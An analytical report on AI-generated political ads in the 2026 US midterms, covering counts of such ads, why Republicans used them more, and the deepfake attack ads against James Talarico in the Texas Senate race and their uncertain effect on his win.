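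In the 2024 New York University experiment, when an attack ad carried an AI disclaimer, viewers were more likely to think badly of the candidate who sponsored it than of the candidate it attacked, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The candidates were fictional, so viewers had no loyalty to either.

The NRSC was less exposed to backlash than the sponsors in that experiment, because it is a committee and its party did not yet have a Texas nominee for voters to punish.

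FiftyPlusOne argues that a labelled deepfake of Talarico may make voters more sceptical of the claims in it. This could happen, but only if viewers notice the label, and the argument relies on the AAPC Foundation's mayoral ad, in which a candidate was promoting himself. If large labels reduce trust and many people miss small ones, a campaign that wants credit for disclosure without losing viewers' trust has a good reason to keep the label small.

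### The experiment nobody has run

Testing the NRSC's defence would require showing some people a politician's real words as text and others a deepfake of the politician saying them. No known experiment has done this.

The closest study is *Unmasking political deception*, by Solomon, Madsen and Zulato. They showed 261 people either real campaign speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, deepfakes of them giving speeches that ChatGPT wrote, or deepfakes of them giving famous old speeches (Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" for Biden and the Gettysburg Address for Trump). Participants found all three kinds about equally authentic and reported similar levels of trust, empathy and inspiration. Their own politics affected their responses much more than the kind of speech did. But the historical speeches were other politicians' words, and no group read the speeches as text.

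Ken Paxton's campaign later made an AI ad about Talarico, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that Paxton would probably be better off "just letting the quotes speak for themselves". A fairly simple experiment could test this by randomly assigning voters to one of six groups.

| What the group sees | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| An unrelated ad | Opinions of Talarico without the tweets |
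| The tweets as text, worded as in the NRSC's ad | The effect of the words alone |
| An actor, clearly not Talarico, reading them | The effect of hearing a performance |
| A deepfake reading only the tweets, with the NRSC's faint label | The effect of seeming to hear Talarico himself |
| The same deepfake with a large, constant label | Whether a better label removes that effect |
| The faintly labelled deepfake with the six invented remarks added | The effect of the remarks |

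The researchers would ask whether people noticed the label, whether they thought Talarico had recorded the video, how proud he seemed of the tweets, and how they would vote. They would ask again a week later and then explain which parts were fake.

Measuring an effect on votes would be expensive because the researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, or more than 26,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in support between two groups in a close race. The largest group in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments had 100 people. But about 175 people per group would be enough to detect a modest difference (0.3 standard deviations) in how proud viewers thought Talarico was of his old tweets.

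## How common were AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms?

By 11 October 2026, campaigns and outside groups had run at least 220 ads made partly or wholly with AI, and Republicans had paid for about four in five of them. The number had risen quickly since the spring. But AI ads accounted for less than 2% of spending on campaign advertising, and not all were deepfakes.

### Counting the ads

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. It published its first count of AI ads in late May and updated it in September and October.

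| Date in 2026 | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the election | Unknown | $187 million | 90%, but see below | Unknown | Unknown |

The remaining ads came from independents and groups without a clear party. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the ads had run in 34 states by October. Republicans accounted for 88% of the money, even more than their share of the ads, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

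The post-election figures are less certain. They come from a very short item, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, in which Deck (2026) credited a Poynter article but did not name who did the counting. It was probably Wesleyan, because Deck's comparison with 2024 fits Wesleyan's figure for that year. Deck also wrote that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Starting from Wesleyan's October count, reaching that share would have required about 200 more ads in just over three weeks, all of them Republican, so the 90% is more likely the Republican share of the money.

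AI-generated ads made up a small part of campaign ad spending, although Axios described AI attack ads as being "everywhere" in June. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, El País, 2026) put all campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion by late October. Advertisers spent just over $100 million on the Ohio Senate race alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is almost three-quarters of what AI ads had cost nationwide since the cycle began.

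### Why the count is too low

No federal rule requires an AI disclaimer, so the researchers mostly have to find the ads themselves. They search for ads that carry a disclaimer, follow news reports, and use information from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Their coders also flag ads that appear to contain AI, which the team then checks.

This works well for obvious deepfakes but less well for a street or a crowd made with good AI software, and nobody can tell by watching an ad whether a chatbot wrote the script. The researchers could also occasionally mistake ordinary visual effects for AI, but they are surely missing many more ads than they wrongly include.

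The method also changed during the year. In May the coders had just started, so the first list depended heavily on disclaimers and press coverage. Some of the growth from 33 ads to 164 therefore reflects a more thorough search, but much of it was probably real. Twenty of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the start of April, and by October Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Dale Leal that the team was adding ads "virtually every day".

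The change in method may also explain why the share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% to 27%. Searching for disclaimers turns up labelled ads, and once the coders began looking for AI visuals, they would have found more unlabelled ones. So the fall doesn't show that campaigns became less open about using AI.

Even so, 69% of the ads in September had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The ads with the most money behind them were less likely than average to carry a disclaimer. Many of the sponsors may not have broken any law. Greenwood counted 30 states that require some sort of disclaimer, and a rule about deepfakes might not cover an AI-generated street scene.

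The Talarico video is hard to count in this kind of tracking if it was an unpaid post. Wesleyan tracks ads on broadcast television, streaming services and the internet, and uses AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to show them. If the NRSC only posted the video on its own account, there was no spending to estimate. The researchers could still have added it to their list because of the news coverage. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 13 dated from before April, but it is unknown whether the Talarico ad was one of them. If it was, it may have raised the number of ads without adding to the dollar total, however many people watched it.

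### What the ads showed

It is also unclear how many of the 220 ads were deepfakes, or how many showed an opponent speaking. Wesleyan counts any ad generated or enhanced with AI, and AdImpact's estimate covers the cost of showing the whole ad, even if the AI part lasts two seconds.

In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released one of the clearest examples of invented speech. In his ad, a fake Jon Ossoff, the state's Democratic senator, supports the government shutdown and says he wouldn't know whether it will hurt farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". Axios reported that Ossoff never said this, and his campaign called the ad an act of deception. Republicans in Loudoun County, Virginia, also invented speech for a fake Abigail Spanberger, the Democrat who won the state's 2025 election for governor.

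Other ads showed invented scenes without dialogue. One in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans had used AI to place opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The tactic long predates AI software, and the 2024 mailer that showed Dade Phelan hugging Nancy Pelosi made the same kind of accusation with a doctored photograph.

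In the Texas Republican primary, Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, presumably to suggest that he was too friendly with Democrats. Cornyn's campaign responded with its own AI satire. Few viewers would have mistaken the dance for news footage. PolitiFact noted that both Democrats and Republicans used AI in the state's primaries.

Campaigns also used AI for scenery, crowds and extras. Rogelberg gives the example of a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage, and the NRSC's ad about Roy Cooper's chauffeurs seems to have used AI in a similar way. This is mostly harmless, but passing off a fake crowd as a real rally is more of a problem because voters may take a crowd's size as evidence of support.

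It is hard to judge how often campaigns used AI for attacks rather than self-promotion. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively for attacks. By September, Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) found that many candidates were also using it to improve their own image. Campaigns may have expanded into self-promotion over the summer, but reporters were also more likely to notice a fake opponent than an AI-generated sunset in a candidate's own ad.

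The Talarico ad doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Most of its words were genuine, unlike the fake Ossoff's, but some were not. A candidate talking to the camera also gives viewers fewer hints that the video is fake than a dancing senator does. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) placed the ad in the "vanguard" of deepfake ads for the midterms.

The NRSC's ad had a label, unlike most of the ads in Wesleyan's count, and the NRSC could fairly point this out. But the comparison makes the ad look somewhat better than it should, because a fake video of an opponent talking needs a label much more than an AI-generated street scene does. It would be better to compare the ad with other realistic deepfakes of opponents, but no figure for those is known.

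### Why Republicans made most of them

The White House's digital team set an example by regularly posting AI-generated content that praised Trump and mocked his critics, and Republican candidates could see that the president approved. Collins defended his deepfake of Ossoff by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

Ridout's explanation, which he gave to Rogelberg, starts with the voters. Campaigns are usually slow to adopt a new technology because they worry about how their own supporters will react. Trump and other Republican leaders had spoken up for the AI industry, so Ridout expected Republican voters to respond to AI ads neutrally or even favourably. There may be something to this, but Republican voters were not uniformly keen on AI. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, 63% of them opposed building data centres in their area, compared with 75% of Democrats. (Someone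 can of course dislike a data centre and enjoy a video of a dancing senator.)

The lower cost of AI ads can't explain the difference between the parties, because the software costs Democrats the same. Overall spending can't explain much of it either. Republicans accounted for about 58% of the two parties' spending on Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, but their share of AI ad spending was 88%.

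Consultants' habits are a more promising explanation, though only a partial one. An AAPC survey found that 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily at work, compared with 49% of Democrats. Greenwood reported that 83% of all consultants surveyed used AI at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier.

But these figures cover all kinds of work, including data analysis and fundraising emails. If the parties had made AI ads in proportion to their consultants' daily use, Democrats would have made roughly 43% of the two parties' total, but they made about 13%. Many Democratic consultants evidently used AI for other work but not in their ads, or at least not in ways Wesleyan detected. The count would understate the Democrats' share if they mostly used AI for things like backgrounds, which are harder to detect than a fake opponent.

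Sarah Kreps of Cornell expected campaigns to copy one another for fear of falling behind. The Wesleyan figures support that idea better within the Republican Party than between the parties. Collins copied the White House, and Cornyn answered Paxton in kind. Ads from Democratic sponsors rose from about six in May to about 26 in October, so some of these sponsors may have been imitating their opponents, but ads from Republican sponsors rose from about 23 to about 178. Kreps may still prove right over a longer period, since one election gives a reluctant party little time to change its mind.

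### Why most national Democrats held back

In April, Axios found that the Democratic Party, "with few exceptions", was not using AI in ads. Many of its operatives worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that many Democrats did use AI but that he saw more scepticism in his party than among Republicans.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed them to use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official said that staff were using AI more than before. The policy applied to the DNC's own employees, so it would not have stopped a Senate campaign from hiring a firm to make a deepfake.

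Democrats also had an electoral reason to hold back. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) described them as betting that voters' worries about fabricated content would hurt those who used AI. The AAPC Foundation's survey of likely voters gave some support to that bet, though people who disapprove of a deepfake may still vote for the party that made it.

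Abstaining also made the Democrats' position more consistent, because members such as Andy Kim were calling for protections against deepfakes. The best-known exception among Democrats is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, whose press office has posted AI-generated images and videos that mock Trump by parodying his style. Newsom was not on the ballot in 2026, and posts on an official account would not normally appear in a count of paid ads.

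Democratic sponsors paid for about 12% of the AI-generated ads Wesleyan had found by October. In September their share of the spending was 14%, or about $11 million. It is unclear how many of their ads attacked an opponent with a deepfake and how many used AI only for ordinary illustrations, such as a picture of a factory.

### The contrast with 2024

The flood of political deepfakes that many people had predicted for 2024 didn't come. Wesleyan found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads that cycle, which makes the October 2026 total at least 2,700 times as large. That multiple may be too high, because Wesleyan called its AI count "a new line of analysis" in May 2026 and may have searched less thoroughly for earlier ads. Never Back Down, for example, made a television ad with a cloned Trump voice in 2023, and showing one ad across Iowa could easily cost more than $50,000. But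 even if Wesleyan missed several million dollars' worth of ads in the 2024 cycle, the increase was very large.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". It argues in part that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution is the hard part.

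That is a good argument about anonymous accounts and foreign influence operations, which often struggle to find an audience. It is less reassuring about American campaigns, which already have large followings and routinely pay for distribution. The $137 million mostly paid to show AI ads to people, and a sponsor with that kind of budget can show voters a fake as easily as any other ad.

Greenwood said the tools had also become more abundant, easier to use and more precise since 2024, which matters to ad-makers working to tight deadlines.

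## What happened in the Texas race after the ad?

Between June and September 2026, Republican campaigns and allied groups released at least nine more ads that used AI to mock James Talarico. Several showed him in scenes that never happened, such as preparing to operate on a child. Talarico responded in October with ads that emphasized they were made without AI, and on 3 November he beat Ken Paxton by about 12 percentage points. Nobody has shown how, if at all, the AI ads affected his vote.

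| Date in 2026 | What the ad shows | Sponsor | Are the words his own? | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Talarico reads old tweets | NRSC | About 83% of them | Small and mostly faint |
| June | He sings in a dress | Citizens for Sanity | No | None |
| June | He preaches in the street | Citizens for Sanity | The sign around his neck quotes him, but the source of the spoken lines is unclear | Unknown |
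| June | He rolls out a mat at the border | Citizens for Sanity | Half of a real remark, reworded | Unknown |
| June | Two women discuss a language called "Talarico" | Citizens for Sanity | It mocks a phrase he used | Unknown |
| August | He is a surgeon | American Principles Project | No | Unknown |
| September | He eats tofu at a football game | Dan Patrick's campaign | Apparently not | Unknown |
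| September | He rewrites the Bible | Paxton's campaign | Real phrases, some reworded, in an invented sermon | Unknown |

### Six ads in June

Over several days in June, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six ads about Talarico with AI-generated content. The group spent $93 million attacking Democrats in 2022. The best known of the ads is a 15-second song, part of a six-figure campaign. In it, a fake Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about giving children hormones and changing their gender. Common Dreams reported that the ad gives no sign that it was made with AI.

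Talarico never said any of the song's lyrics. The PolitiFact article *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) called the line about "changing the gender of all your offspring" inaccurate. In an interview on 8 June, the day before the song came out, Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

The song is loosely based on a 2023 podcast interview in which the host asked Talarico what he loved besides family and friends. He named the trans children who had come to the state Capitol "to advocate for their humanity". Citizens for Sanity turned his praise for young protesters into a wish to change other people's children.

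The depiction of Talarico as a street preacher is closer to things he said. The fake Talarico looks dishevelled and wears a sign reading "God is nonbinary", a real Talarico quotation from 2021. He shouts that Jesus was "a radical feminist" who helped him reckon with his whiteness, while a woman hurries three children past. Tuquero does not say where the shouted lines came from.

In the border ad, Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" as tattooed men with guns cheer. This reverses his meaning, because in the debate remark it draws on, he also called for a lock on the door, as PolitiFact reported when it checked an earlier Paxton ad. The ad about a new language, the mildest of the four Tuquero describes and probably the fairest, mocks "neighbors with a uterus", a phrase Talarico did use when discussing reproductive issues.

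The ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer than 1.4 million people saw them.

### The surgeon

An ad that had appeared by 9 August shows Talarico as a surgeon. It copies "Daisy", Lyndon Johnson's 1964 ad in which a girl picks the petals off a flower before a nuclear explosion. In the remake the girl ends up in a hospital bed wearing an oxygen mask, and Talarico tells her to "keep counting". A narrator says that "the trans industry preys on confused children".

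Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) identifies the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, as the sponsor of the ad it covers. It says the group acted "on behalf of" Paxton and quotes a Mother Jones writer who called the ad the Paxton campaign's own attack. There is no evidence that his campaign made or approved the ad.

The hospital scene is entirely made up, and it implies a policy Talarico says he opposes. Republicans could point to his 2023 vote against SB 14, the Texas law that bans transition procedures for minors. But he had also voted for 18 failed amendments to narrow the bill, including one that would have limited it to a ban on surgery. PolitiFact reviewed this record in September, when another group's ad said he had supported taxpayer-funded "sex change surgeries on young children". It rated the claim False,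 according to Newsroom America's summary, *PolitiFact Rates Texas Senate Ad Claim False, Rejects Trump's AI 'Hoax' Comparison* (2026).

### Paxton's invented sermon

Two Republican candidates used Talarico's likeness in September. Over the Labor Day weekend, Patrick posted an ad in which a fake Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the name for the team's fans, the "12th Man", has to be so gendered. Few viewers would probably mistake this for news footage.

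Paxton's ad, "King James", was more serious. His campaign released it to coincide with the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. According to Rahmanan's *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, the ad shows Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis and illustrating it with a portrait of himself in a crown. He begins, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary," then says that God created six genders. Paxton appears at the end and says he approved the message.

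This ad mixes real and invented material more thoroughly than any of the others:

- "God is nonbinary" is real, but Talarico said it in a speech about school sports, and the campaign reworded it to sound like scripture.
- The "six genders" come from a 2021 debate in which he discussed chromosomes and biological sex. He did not say that God had created six genders.
- He did call himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". The ad leaves out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings so radical, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*.

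FactCheck.org came to a similar conclusion. In *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, Gore (2026) wrote that the fake Talarico repeats several statements the real one made, but some are missing their context. Axios reported that the campaign had also altered some of Talarico's wording.

JT Ennis, Talarico's spokesman, said Paxton was using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth", according to the San Antonio Current. Ennis had not made that complaint about the NRSC's ad in March.

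### What conservatives said about the ads

Some conservatives defended Paxton's ad the same way the NRSC had defended its own. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) says in its headline that he did so "with James Talarico's own words", but its summary says the AI Talarico reads "a fictional monologue". Both descriptions are partly true, but a voter who sees only the ad can't tell which phrases are quotations.

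Criticism from the right was rare. Frank DeVito, senior counsel at the conservative Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" in response to the June song, but said that using AI to show an opponent saying or doing what he never did "is not good". Common Dreams quoted opponents of Talarico who boasted of winning the midterms by "programming boomers with AI brainrot ads".

### Did the NRSC start this?

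The NRSC's ad, which used real tweets, was the first known AI ad about Talarico. Most of the later ones were more fictional, with invented scenes, but the evidence that the NRSC's ad led to them is weak.

Ads with invented scenes were already common. In December 2025, three months before its ad showing Talarico reading his tweets, the NRSC released one showing Janet Mills handing a child a hormone kit. During the Texas primary, Paxton's campaign showed Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, and all three candidates used AI in ads, according to the Washington Examiner. In the runoff, Cornyn's campaign released a parody of the song "Love Shack" that showed an AI Paxton in a car beside "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", according to FOX 26's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*. Paxton later made an ad of this kind about Talarico.

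Little of the NRSC's material reappeared in the later ads, either. "God is nonbinary" is in the NRSC's March ad, the street preacher ad and "King James", but it was circulating before any of them. The welcome mat, the six genders and the remark about trans children, all used in the later ads, are not in the NRSC's.

The attacks did not become steadily more fictional. In late May, between the NRSC's tweets and the song, a super PAC supporting Paxton ran a 60-second ad made up of Talarico's past remarks, including one that the American flag is "a complicated symbol". The Dallas Observer checked clips of that remark and the one about six genders in what it called Paxton's ad, and found that both lacked important context. In the second, Talarico was passing on something he had learned and was himself surprised by the number. The clips were misleading but real, and by September Paxton was again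 using real phrases, though in a fake sermon.

The sponsors' different tastes may explain much of the change. Citizens for Sanity was already making provocative ads about transgender people four years earlier. The NRSC may still have encouraged it and others by running a long, realistic deepfake of Talarico with few obvious repercussions. No later sponsor is known to have said that the NRSC's ad influenced it, or to have shared an ad-maker with the NRSC, though either would strengthen that explanation.

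The invented scenes are further from the truth than the NRSC's March ad, but viewers are probably less likely to believe they happened. Sandra Cai, who founded a company that detects deepfakes, thought that ad was realistic enough to influence even savvy viewers. Few people will believe that Talarico sang in a dress or moonlights as a surgeon. The risk with these ads is that viewers dismiss the scene but still believe the claim behind it, that he wants to operate on children.

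### How Talarico answered

Talarico began to back away from some of his old remarks before the June ads. According to The Daily Wire, he told CBS News in late May that he "certainly" regretted some statements and that some had "missed the mark", but he also accused Paxton of clipping his "cringy comments" to distract from corruption.

In March he had said only that he would probably have worded his tweets differently. His later regret makes "King James" less fair, because the fake Talarico repeats the nonbinary line with relish more than three months after the real Talarico expressed doubts about it. Conservatives were unimpressed, and a Washington Examiner column, *James Talarico’s problematic ‘God is nonbinary’ timeline*, called his regret a "politically timed and motivated quasi-retreat". The timing invites suspicion because he was by then facing a general election in a conservative state.

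In October, Talarico responded directly to the AI ads with an ad that Shuham (2026) describes in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The real Talarico walks through a dim warehouse among rows of televisions playing the Republican attacks. He denies belonging to the Chinese Communist Party or supporting sex change surgery for children, and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is "bad enough".

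In the spring, Max Flugrath had urged Democrats to rely less on rebuttals and show voters the real candidate. Talarico rebutted the attacks and showed himself to voters at the same time. This meant paying to air the attacks again, but by October so many Texans had presumably seen them that he had little reason to keep quiet.

Another of his ads accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres and carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". The notice turned the disclosure label into a selling point, and it suited the ad's subject because data centres were unpopular with voters in both parties. It applied only to the ad, not to the whole campaign. Many Democrats were using AI in ways voters didn't see. About 200 campaigns, from school boards to federal races, used a tool that tracks what chatbots tell voters about candidates. It is not known whether Talarico's campaign was one of them.

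On 6 October Talarico's campaign released a human-made ad that parodied sports betting apps and invited viewers to bet on Paxton "voting to protect puppy abusers". Paxton had voted in 2011 against higher bond fees for people appealing animal cruelty rulings. PolitiFact rated the ad's claim Mostly False, according to *PolitiFact Debunks Talarico Mental Hospital Claim, Rates Paxton Puppy Ad Mostly False* (2026).

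### The result

Talarico won by about 12 points, a far larger margin than most people would have predicted in March. He became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Beto O'Rourke, the Democrat who had come closest in recent decades, lost to Ted Cruz by 2.6 points in 2018.

Some early accounts made the win look even bigger. Newsweek's *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026), published just after 10 p.m. Texas time on election night, gave Talarico 60% of the vote. That would mean a lead of about 20 points, so the figure probably came from a partial count.

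### Why the result doesn't settle the argument

A 12-point win for Talarico doesn't show whether the ads worked, because we don't know how he would have done without them. If he would otherwise have won by 14 points, the ads worked by cutting his margin by two points, even though Paxton lost. If he would have won by 10, they backfired, and if he would have won by 12 anyway, they had no effect.

Three surveys from around the time of "King James" had Talarico five points ahead, three points ahead and one point behind, The Advocate reported. He then won by a much larger margin, but this is weak evidence that Paxton's ad drove voters away, because 19% of people in one of those polls backed neither man, the polls may have underestimated Talarico from the start, and much else happened in the last two months of the campaign.

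Paxton's record is the most obvious alternative explanation. He entered the general election after an impeachment and a public divorce, and Cornyn had spent the spring advertising Paxton's scandals to Republican voters. According to Radcliffe, Talarico attracted some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton.

Other Texas Democrats also had a very good night. *Texas election results* (Vasquez, 2026) reported that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott, and The Texas Tribune's *Live* (2026) reported that several Democrats were heading for statewide office. So deepfakes aren't needed to explain Talarico's win. Comparing his result with Hinojosa's wouldn't isolate the effect of the deepfakes, because the two faced different opponents and Patrick's football ad had also used her likeness.

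Democrats argued that aggressive immigration enforcement had mobilised Hispanic voters and worried moderates. If that is right, the issue hurt Republicans in Texas, though they had expected it to help.

Forward Texas, the main super PAC behind Talarico, had raised about $88 million by mid-October. Elon Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which spent much of it supporting Paxton. A six-figure campaign for a song about trans children is small by comparison, and any effect it had would be very hard to detect.

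Talarico was unusually vulnerable to some of these attacks because he had said many things that sounded strange to conservative Christians. But other attacks were unusually ill-suited to him, since he was a seminarian who quoted Scripture comfortably and whom Radcliffe credits with making faith a strength for Democrats. Voters who had heard him talk about religion may have found the fake sermon less convincing, though that is a guess.

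The sponsors may have had aims besides changing votes. Rahmanan suggests that getting people to watch and share such ads may have become as important as persuading them. The ad could have been worth making even if it changed no votes, provided it brought in donations or encouraged Republican activists, but the sponsors have not published figures on either.

### The post-election verdicts

No pollster is known to have asked Texans whether the AI ads affected their vote. The answers would be weak evidence anyway, because people often misjudge what influenced them and few like to admit that an attack ad did.

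*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a national analysis NPR published in late November, called Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try.

The headline is stronger than the election results justify. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and had a bad year, but the ads could still have helped them a little. The radio version, *Postmortem of AI ads*, added that AI companies collected data during the campaign that would help target future ads at very specific audiences. If those data show which voters saw which ads, and the companies are willing to share them, researchers could look for an effect in Texas.
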